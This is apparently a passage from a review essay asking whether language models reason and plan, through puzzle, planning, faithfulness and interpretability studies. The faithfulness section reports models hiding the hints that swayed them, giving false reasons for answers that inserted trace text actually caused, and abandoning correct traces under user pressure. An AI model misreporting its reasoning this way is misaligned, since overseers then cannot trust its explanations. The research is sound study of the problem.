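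"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, which write a long trace before answering, with versions of the same models that answer directly. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times and had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

On small puzzles, models that answered directly matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point their reasoning traces also became shorter, although they were well under the length limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out, made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the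 models had not developed general reasoning abilities.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, replied that the experiments had measured the wrong thing and raised three main objections. First, listing thousands of moves could exceed a model's output limit, and models sometimes wrote that they would stop early to avoid a very long answer. Second, some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Third, models did far better when Lawsen asked for a program instead of a list of moves. Several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote short programs that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" but ran only a few trials.

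The output limit is a weak explanation. By Lawsen's own estimate, a limit of 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues added in a revised version of their paper that, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of 255.

Small errors that add up are another possible explanation, but a constant error rate doesn't fit where the first mistakes occurred. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all $T$ tokens right with probability $p^T$. For 10,000 tokens, that is only about 37% even when $p = 0.9999$. At a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at roughly the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and went wrong before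 move 50 with 12. Random sampling doesn't explain the failures either, because DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier when the Apple team made it always choose its most probable token.

The models succeeded with programs, but this is ambiguous evidence of reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have recalled the code. Lawsen showed that the models had the method available in some form. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Shojaee and colleagues that the models couldn't reliably carry out the method by hand, even when it was given to them.

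Two other teams tested whether shorter answers would help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves per request, starting each time from the position it had reached. They ran each puzzle size ten times, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution.

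*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) made the puzzle more like the coding agent's situation. The model made one move at a time with a tool call, and the software blocked illegal moves and displayed the new position, so the model didn't have to keep track of the disks. The performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they tended to get stuck in loops. Each condition was run only once, so the exact sizes aren't very reliable.

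The results for River Crossing were the opposite. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three seats, six or more pairs cannot get across. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this and dropped those cases, but noted that the models had mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though three pairs need only 11 moves. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and four seats. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others over one pair at a time, repeating the same two crossings. Still, the model could produce a correct sequence of nearly 200 moves. The hardest solvable cases had four or five pairs and three seats, where very few sequences work.

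Shojaee and colleagues established that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure in text. Lawsen established that some of the test cases were faulty and that failing to list the moves doesn't mean a model lacks the method. The replications showed that output length probably doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi results and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. None of this shows that the models weren't reasoning. A person reciting 255 moves without a board would probably slip too, and we would not conclude that they couldn't reason. The puzzles also test planning, which has its own benchmarks.

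### Difficult proofs and easy questions

By late 2026, AI was contributing to mathematics that no model could have memorised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two examples. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a Lean formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of functions closely connected with prime numbers. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step.

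A proof that passes this check meets the validity standard, so it doesn't merely look right. People only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they had in mind.

The check provides less direct evidence of dependence. A finished proof records which lines follow from which, but not how the system found them. The system might have generated thousands of attempts and used Lean to reject the bad ones. But random attempts would practically never yield a long proof, and a model cannot recall a proof that nobody has written, so something in the process must be sensitive to which steps follow from which. Calling this process pattern matching means accepting that pattern matching can solve problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades.

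Kelly and colleagues studied the opposite end of the scale with a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Within a family, the names, numbers or layout change but the logic stays the same. The team tested 18 models without tools and sampled six answers to each question.

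On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some drop is inevitable with such a demanding measure. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on every try would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on particular questions. A model that fails somewhere in a family usually fails on just one of the four questions and gets the other three right every time. That pattern doesn't fit a model that lacks the skill altogether, or one that applies a general rule and ignores the details.

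These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than the headline figures suggest. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, and the best models did considerably better on text-only families. The team also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual human raters made mistakes too, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody measured how consistent they were across 16 tries.

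The more revealing mistakes were the 8% of wrong answers in which the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, missing the detail the question had changed. We would expect such mistakes from the imaginary system that had stored the answer 39. But the failures to carry out simple text procedures, which resemble the Tower of Hanoi failures, came mostly from the smallest and fastest models.

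### Did the written steps produce the answer?

The coding agent's explanation of its edit is part of a reasoning trace, and a programmer might want to rely on it. A trace is called faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. There is some evidence that writing a trace affects the answer. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its 16-in-a-row score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but by only about three points on visual questions. These results don't show which parts of the trace matter, or whether they matter for the reasons given in them.

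One test of whether a model's trace is faithful uses a planted hint. The researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is 37". If the model switches to 37, the hint influenced it, and a faithful trace ought to mention this. Chen, Benton and colleagues used such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises their result as showing that reasoning models rarely mention the hints that influence them. The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, in which probes of a model's internal activity predicted whether it would use a hint. Before the model had written any of its trace, the probes did as well as another language model that read the whole trace.

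Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful. Suppose the professor's hint leads the model to write 4 × 12 = 46, and then 46 − 9 = 37. The trace never mentions the professor, but the hint changed the answer by changing the steps. They found that unmentioned hints can affect answers this way. With a larger budget for generating text, models mentioned the hints up to 90% of the time in some settings. These findings are a good defence of traces as part of the causal process, but they are less reassuring for a programmer who wants to know why the agent wrote 46.

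Researchers can also alter the trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the trace, as if the model had written it, saying that the model should leave out Einstein. Some insertions gave a mild reason, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. They then asked the model why Einstein was missing.

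| Model | Named the item, no insertion | Named it after an extreme insertion | Named it after a mild insertion | Gave the inserted reason when asked (extreme) | Gave the inserted reason when asked (mild) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text changed the answers, so the models used these traces. Their later explanations usually gave some other reason, for example that the list favoured a diversity of fields. An agent's later explanation is therefore worse evidence than its trace. However, the insertion was close to an instruction, and there is no correct list of the greatest scientists. A model that follows an instruction in its trace may still ignore a faulty step in a calculation.

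Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied problems that do have correct answers, in mathematics, logic and science. They cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in its answer after $i$ sentences. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence with the largest jump in confidence:

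$$i^* = \arg\max_i \, (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In the pen problem, the boundary might be the sentence "48 − 9 = 39". Confidence usually rose in one big step. In one set of traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. After the boundary, models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but the answer hardly ever changed. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those from Google's gemma-4-26B.

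The researchers also changed 20% of the numbers in some of gpt-oss-20b's traces. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. This supports the idea that the early steps produce the answer and the later ones don't. The comparison is not quite fair, because when the researchers changed the earlier numbers they also removed the rest of the trace, so the model had no later steps to help it recover.

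According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model that reads a finished trace tends to copy whatever answer the trace states, even if the steps point to a different one. If an altered number is the stated answer, the model may therefore copy it without relying on the calculation. Scalena and colleagues left out every problem that the model could solve without a trace, so their figures probably overstate how often traces matter.

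Other results from 2026 are similar. Across nine models with downloadable weights, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the most common mismatch was a trace that continued after the model had settled on its answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a stranger failure. When a user kept challenging a model over several turns, the trace sometimes still reached the right conclusion while the final answer was wrong. This bears on the taking condition, since a system that took its steps to support 39 should not go on to answer 37. (People give in to pressure as well, but they usually know that they are doing it.)

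Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model, though they would keep using traces for monitoring. The evidence supports this caution, but it also supports the claim that part of the trace often produces the answer when a model cannot solve a problem at once. To test whether this is true of the edit to line 40, the programmer could change the trace to put the fault at line 52 and see which line the agent edits.

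### Is it only pattern matching?

Some sceptics think such experiments cannot show reasoning, because of how language models work. Højer describes a model as a Markov process, in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the text currently in its context window. Training adjusts these probabilities to match a body of text. Nothing in the training objective requires the model's output to be logical, so any logical behaviour reflects regularities in the data and is not guaranteed. Højer prefers to call this "inference", in the statistical sense.

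*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about abduction, or inference to a likely explanation. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may conclude that it rained. A model can produce the same sentence, but Floridi and colleagues argue that it does so because people's writing contains many such explanations. It doesn't check the explanation against the world, and it has no way to discover that a sprinkler wet the lawn instead.

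Højer is right that training does not guarantee consistency, and the results on reworded questions support this. The Markov description is weaker evidence against reasoning, because it also fits any computer with a finite memory, including one that runs a theorem prover. Such a computer's next state depends only on its current state. If that ruled out reasoning, the theorem prover would not reason either. The description does not specify how the process gets from one state to the next, which is what matters for dependence.

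Floridi and colleagues' point about checking applies better to a chat model than to the coding agent. The agent can propose that line 40 is at fault, change it, run the tests and drop the idea if they still fail. Floridi and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that a model's need for other systems only proves their point. They are right if the question is about the model alone, but the programmer is relying on the model and harness together.

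The argument also assumes that human reasoning works differently. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this by giving 142 people and 46 language models the same short everyday scenarios. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the participant has to say where the painting is now. The answer is still north, because turning around doesn't change where north is. People averaged only 71%, and irrelevant details affected their answers. For instance, they did better when the thing to the north was a distant city.

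The models tended to make the same mistakes. In another scenario, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. About 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder. A second group of participants often repeated their errors when they saw a question again, so inattention doesn't explain the results. Some of the errors may be reasonable guesses about what the question meant, since in a story that mentions stew and a stove, the stew is usually on the stove.

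Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a scenario, such as "north of", and others to its content, such as the painting. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect. This is evidence about how the models produce humanlike answers, but it supports the claim about people only indirectly, because the researchers couldn't do the same to a human brain.

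If their interpretation is right, sensitivity to irrelevant content cannot by itself show that a model isn't reasoning, unless we would say the same of people in everyday life. But people can step back and notice the mistake about the painting, and they can use pen and paper when a problem calls for strict logic. The strongest models that Studdiford and Lupyan tested made fewer of these mistakes than people did, and their answers resembled people's less. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. The researchers suspect that these models have learned better patterns rather than more abstract rules, but they couldn't examine the models' internals to check.

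## Can AI systems plan, judged by what they do?

After concluding that line 40 is at fault, the coding agent could edit the line at once or first check which other files use the same function. It plans if it chooses between these options by representing where each would lead. That is hard to observe, so most tests check whether a system can write down a sequence of steps that would reach a goal, which is easier to observe.

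### What a planning problem consists of

Most of these tests come from classical planning, a branch of AI in which the planner knows the whole starting situation and every action has a predictable result. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A state is the set of facts true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes. The goal is a set of facts to make true. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, that leads to the goal.

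Suppose that a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the package has to get to London.

| Action | Preconditions | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load in Paris | Truck in Paris, package in Paris | Package in Paris | Package in truck |
| Drive to London | Truck in Paris | Truck in Paris | Truck in London |
| Unload in London | Truck in London, package in truck | Package in truck | Package in London |

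"Load, drive, unload" is a plan, but "drive, load, unload" is not, because once the truck has left Paris it cannot load the package there. If another road goes through Lille, "load, drive to Lille, drive to London, unload" is also a valid plan, but it takes four actions instead of three.

Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, including the detour. Optimal planning requires the plan that uses the least of some resource, such as time or fuel, which is the shortest plan if every action uses the same amount. A program can check that a plan is valid by stepping through it once, but to show that a plan is optimal, it has to rule out every valid plan that uses less.

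### Early results and meaningless names

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues built *PlanBench* (2022) to test language models on problems of this kind. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks one block at a time. The same group reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 Blocksworld problems written in ordinary English.

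They then changed the words but not the rules. "Pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the phrase for a block being on the table became "planet". GPT-4 solved one problem out of 600. When they used random strings instead, it solved none. (The results in *PlanBench* are slightly better, at 26 and 12 out of 600.)

A classical planner does equally well with any names because it only matches symbols. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's success with the original words was more likely due to pattern matching than to reasoning. That is fair for GPT-4, because it clearly could not work out a plan from the stated rules alone. But a model that uses the meaning of "unstack" may still be planning. People also use what words mean, and many would plan more slowly if "unstack" were renamed "feast".

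OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did much better. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random names. Its performance fell quickly on a set of 110 harder problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that a model from the o1 family took 82 seconds on average for a renamed problem, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine models on five kinds of problem, and the best two solved 63.4%.

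### 360 new problems

The PlanBench problems had at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used problems with up to 477 blocks in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, deliveries, lifts and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, so that no model could have seen the answers.

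Each model received the rules, the problem, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. A program checked every plan and accepted any valid one. For comparison, the researchers gave three classical planners 30 minutes per problem. They also repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names |
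|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 problems is small and depends on the mix of domains. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the planetary rover problems, it solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. But the improvement over earlier models is large. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift, although models from earlier the same year went wrong in the Tower of Hanoi within a few hundred moves.

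In its reasoning traces, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised Blocksworld, Sokoban, a floor-painting domain and the delivery domain from their structure, despite the scrambled names, but it never identified the other four. If the model had relied on remembered solutions, scrambling should have reduced its score less in the domains it recognised. Instead, it solved seven fewer problems in each group. This is good evidence against recall as the main explanation, though the model may have recognised some domains without writing it down.

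The language models need far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning traces when the names were scrambled, sometimes reaching its limit of about 65,000 tokens.

Results still vary a lot between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 50 Blocksworld problems with misleading names. Gemini-3-flash solved 97% without help, and GPT-5.4 solved 33%. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across the paper's four PlanBench datasets, against about 28% for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect its settings more than its ability. Another model judged the answers, which adds some uncertainty. GPT-5.4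 solved all of the Blocksworld problems when it instead translated them into formal language and passed them to a classical planner.

### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues did not test whether models could find the shortest plan. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* by giving Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems whose shortest plan they could calculate. In one problem, the model has to put block 3 on block 16, but seven blocks are stacked on block 3 and three on block 16. Moving each of those ten blocks to the table takes two actions, and so does moving block 3 onto block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

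In a series of problems with increasing numbers of blocks in the goal, Gemini 3 Pro still found some shortest plans when there were more than 100. The classical planners began to fail, or to return plans longer than necessary, at about 25 blocks, but they had only 60 seconds per problem. Bohnet and colleagues say the model tracks the optimum with "near-perfect precision", which is hard to reconcile with their own totals. It found a valid plan for about 58% of problems in this series and a shortest plan for only 21%. When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that clearing one could affect the other, it found valid plans at the same rate but shortest plans for only 10% of problems. The valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long.

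A model can also help to find shortest plans without writing the plans itself. In *LeanPlan*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for each domain, which is a formula that estimates how many actions remain. A search program called A* uses the estimate to decide which states to explore next. A* is guaranteed to return an optimal plan if the estimate $h(s)$ is never higher than the true remaining cost $h^*(s)$:

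$$h(s) \le h^*(s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

For a lift, the model's formula for estimating the number of actions left was $h = 2W + R + F$. Each of the $W$ waiting passengers has to board and leave, each of the $R$ riders has to leave, and the lift has to move to $F$ more floors. With three people waiting, one riding and four floors to visit, the estimate is 11. No single action can lower the estimate by more than one, and it is zero at the goal, so every plan from that state needs at least 11 actions.

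The model also wrote a proof of this property for each of 13 domains, and the proof checker Lean verified them. The system optimally solved 281 of 900 competition problems and 67 of 270 problems in new domains, while the leading classical planner, Scorpion, solved 221 and 51. This combined system clearly plans, since A* generates future states and compares them. It is less clear whether a model is planning when it writes the plan itself.

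### What a valid plan leaves open

Corrêa and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld problems by moving every block to the table and then building the goal towers. This method works for every Blocksworld problem. A system that follows it has to keep track of which block is on top, but it doesn't have to compare the outcomes of different courses of action.

The length of reasoning traces is some evidence that models follow the consequences of each step. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, as one might expect if it were simulating the actions one by one. They acknowledge that it could also be applying a repetitive pattern.

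The delivery problem has the same ambiguity. A driver who compares routes and one who has made the same trip every day for years may both load the package, drive to London and unload it. Telling them apart requires changing the situation so that the routine is no longer a good idea.

### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have used this approach with animals since the early 1980s, in a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food worthless to the rat, for instance by letting it eat its fill, and gives it the lever again. No food arrives during the test, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. If the rat stops pressing, psychologists call its behaviour goal-directed, because it was pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing, they call the behaviour habitual, because the lever triggers the response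 whatever the food is worth.

People can stop an action because its result has lost value only if they know what the action leads to, so continuing to respond doesn't always mean that a habit is too strong. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes an experiment by Gillan and colleagues on people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. After hearing that some outcomes were now worthless, the patients kept responding for them more often than healthy participants did, but they also knew less about which response earned which outcome.

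Researchers in reinforcement learning make a closely related distinction. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation, without recording where the action leads. A model-based learner stores a map of what leads to what, along with the reward in each place, and calculates the best action when it needs one. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model.)

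Suppose a truck can leave Paris by the coast road, which goes through Calais to London, or by the inland road, which goes through Lille to Brussels. A delivery pays 10 in London and 6 in Brussels. A common model-free method, Q-learning, updates the value of action $a$ in situation $s$ after each step. In its simplest form, with the learning rate set to 1, the new value is

$$Q(s,a) = R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

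where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let all values start at zero. On the first trip to London, driving on from Calais gets a value of 10. On the second, that value passes back to the choice in Paris, so taking the coast road is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The inland road ends up at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

Now London stops paying for deliveries. The truck learns this on a few trips that start in Calais, and then has to choose a road in Paris again. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 9 for the coast road, so it takes that road. The model-based learner works out that the coast road leads to a worthless delivery and goes inland.

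However, a learner can pass this test without a full map. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of research on brains and machines, points out that an animal might store where each choice usually ends up, and multiply that by what each place is now worth. To rule this out, the experimenter can keep the payments the same and change where the roads lead. Suppose the road from Calais now leads to Brussels and the road from Lille leads to London, and the truck learns this on trips that start in those two towns.

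| What the learner has stored | London stops paying | The roads after Calais and Lille swap |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each action | Still takes the coast road | Still takes the coast road |
| Where each choice usually ends, and what each place pays | Goes inland | Still takes the coast road |
| Which road leads where, and what each place pays | Goes inland | Goes inland |

The table gives each learner's first choice back in Paris. Even the model-free learner will change its behaviour after enough bad trips, so later choices are less informative.

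These tests complement the ones that scramble names. A planner should act differently after devaluation or a map change, because these alter the consequences of its actions, but not after scrambling, which leaves the consequences the same.

### Habits in language models

Language models sometimes fail in ways that look habitual. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky trained a model to plan, then tested it on Blocksworld problems with misleading names. It solved none of them, and tended to ignore the new rules and write the actions of ordinary Blocksworld. Something similar may explain why the model Arghal and colleagues studied sometimes fetched a key when there was no door to open.

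Persistence is not a reliable sign of a goal either. In one task in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, and the tower falls down partway through. The paper treats rebuilding it, rather than giving up, as a sign of goal-directedness. Another task counts how many times a model measures a block's height before settling on an estimate. The researchers warn that a model may keep measuring only because it is stuck in a loop, so the count doesn't separate habitual from deliberate behaviour.

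Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents, though they have not run it. The experimenter would train two identical copies of an agent with rewards, giving one copy much more training than the other, then make the reward worthless and test both copies without feedback. If only the copy with more training kept taking the rewarded action, and it still had the information about which action earned which reward, that would suggest a habit formed by repetition.

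They do not think the behaviour alone would prove much, because a simple task can be solved in many ways. Language models are also trained on text about habits, so an agent might reproduce the behaviour that text describes. Their most informative test would therefore be to switch off the part of the network that links a cue directly to a response, if researchers can find such a part.

### Does agency require planning?

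A system that fails every one of these tests might still be an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, offers an account of minimal agency, the most basic difference between agents and everything else. On what he calls the instrumental view, a system is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

- it has come to respond differently to different inputs through a process that involves learning;
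- that process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and that it works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions.

The model-free truck and the model-based truck both qualify, because each learned to prefer the coast road for what it led to. A classical planner doesn't qualify, because it learned nothing. An image classifier learns, but its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for what it leads to.

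Butlin applies the same argument to language models trained only to predict the next word. During that training, a model's predictions do not change the text it sees next. But Schulz and Scheuber note that developers now also train language models with rewards that depend on the outcome of many steps in a software environment. A coding agent trained this way would seem to meet both conditions, even if everything it does is habitual.

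On this view, behaviour can't settle whether a system is an agent. Suppose engineers record everything the model-free truck does and train a second system to copy it by showing it the right output for each situation. The two would behave identically, but on Butlin's account only the first is an agent, because only its training was sensitive to what its actions led to. This is a reasonable way to explain why a system has its dispositions. For predicting what the two systems will do next, the difference matters only if it leads them to behave differently in new situations.

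*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires more, taking the essential property of an agent to be the ability to model what would happen if it acted in one way or another. The model-free truck lacks this ability, so on this view it would not be an agent. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) allows for several forms of agency and argues that systems which use a model to search forward may act for reasons. Butlin's approach seems better because it separates whether a system is an agent from whether it plans.

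### When the repository changes midway

A programmer could run versions of these tests on the coding agent by changing the repository (the project's shared files) while the agent repairs auth.ts. The agent's weights stay the same, so any change in its behaviour has to come from what it reads during the session.

A colleague could make the outcome worthless by retiring the old login page, leaving auth.ts and its failing test in place, and adding a note that both will be deleted that evening. An agent that was editing the file to get the login page working should stop, or ask whether the repair is still wanted. An agent that has learned to respond to every failing test with an edit will carry on. An agent whose goal is simply to pass the tests might also carry on, so the programmer would have to state clearly what the repair is for.

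To change the map, the colleague could keep the login page but move its code to a new file, session.ts, so that edits to auth.ts no longer have an effect. The goal is as valuable as before, but the agent now has to reach it by editing the new file.

The programmer should look at the first edit after the change, before the agent runs the tests again. If the agent edits auth.ts, sees the test fail and only then turns to session.ts, it may just be reacting to the error. The programmer should also check that the agent read the note, because an agent that missed it would make the same mistake as one acting out of habit. A comparison run should include an irrelevant change, such as a new logo, because an agent that drops its work whenever anything changes would otherwise pass the first test.

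A correct first edit would still be weak evidence on its own, because programmers often move code between files and the model has probably read many examples in which somebody then edited the new file. A better test would use situations that are unlikely to appear in its training data. For example, a note might say that in this project, saving a file whose name begins with "a" locks every other file for an hour. An agent that needs to edit both files should then start with session.ts. If the agent makes the right first move across dozens of odd rules like this, and changes its move when the rule changes, it is very unlikely to be following a stored routine.

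## Can planning be detected inside a model?

Changing the repository halfway through a run can show that the coding agent responds to consequences, but not when a plan forms or where in the model it is located. To learn this, researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They usually begin with a rhyming couplet, which is a much smaller task than a code repair.

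Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Either planning or improvising could produce this line. A model that plans would choose "rabbit" first and then write "like a starving" to lead to it, while a model that improvises would choose each word to fit the ones before it and look for a rhyme only at the end.

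A language model could plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. It computes thousands of activations at every position in the text, and its attention heads make these available at later positions. The activations at the end of the first line could therefore represent "rabbit" while the model writes the six words before it. Training a model to predict the next word can even favour this, because a poet with "rabbit" in mind chose the earlier words to fit it, so a model that predicts the rhyme early will predict those words better.

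### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can also look for a planned rhyme with a probe, the tool Arghal and colleagues used to read a map of the grid from a model's activations. They might train it on many couplets to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the end of the first. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that word, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output far in advance, although the task requires no planning.

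A probe also finds only what the researcher trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder, which is more open-ended, rewrites a model's activations as a long list of numbers called features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as rabbits. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. A related tool, the transcoder, imitates one component of the model, which lets researchers trace how one feature activates another.

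To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can suppress it, amplify it, or use activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from a run on a different text. If suppressing the "rabbit" feature at the end of the first line changes how the second line ends, the feature affected the ending. Strong interventions can also break a model, so a good experiment compares them with random changes.

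### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Games made good early test cases because researchers can work out the best future moves and then look for them in the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally searches through possible moves. They used only its network, which proposes a move in a single pass, without searching. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4.

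If the network looks ahead to the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice of g6. The researchers replaced the network's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered board. Doing this to the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A probe identified the player's second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when used on a network with random weights.

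The study covered only hard puzzles with one clear solution, and it didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network does compare them and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, although its look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

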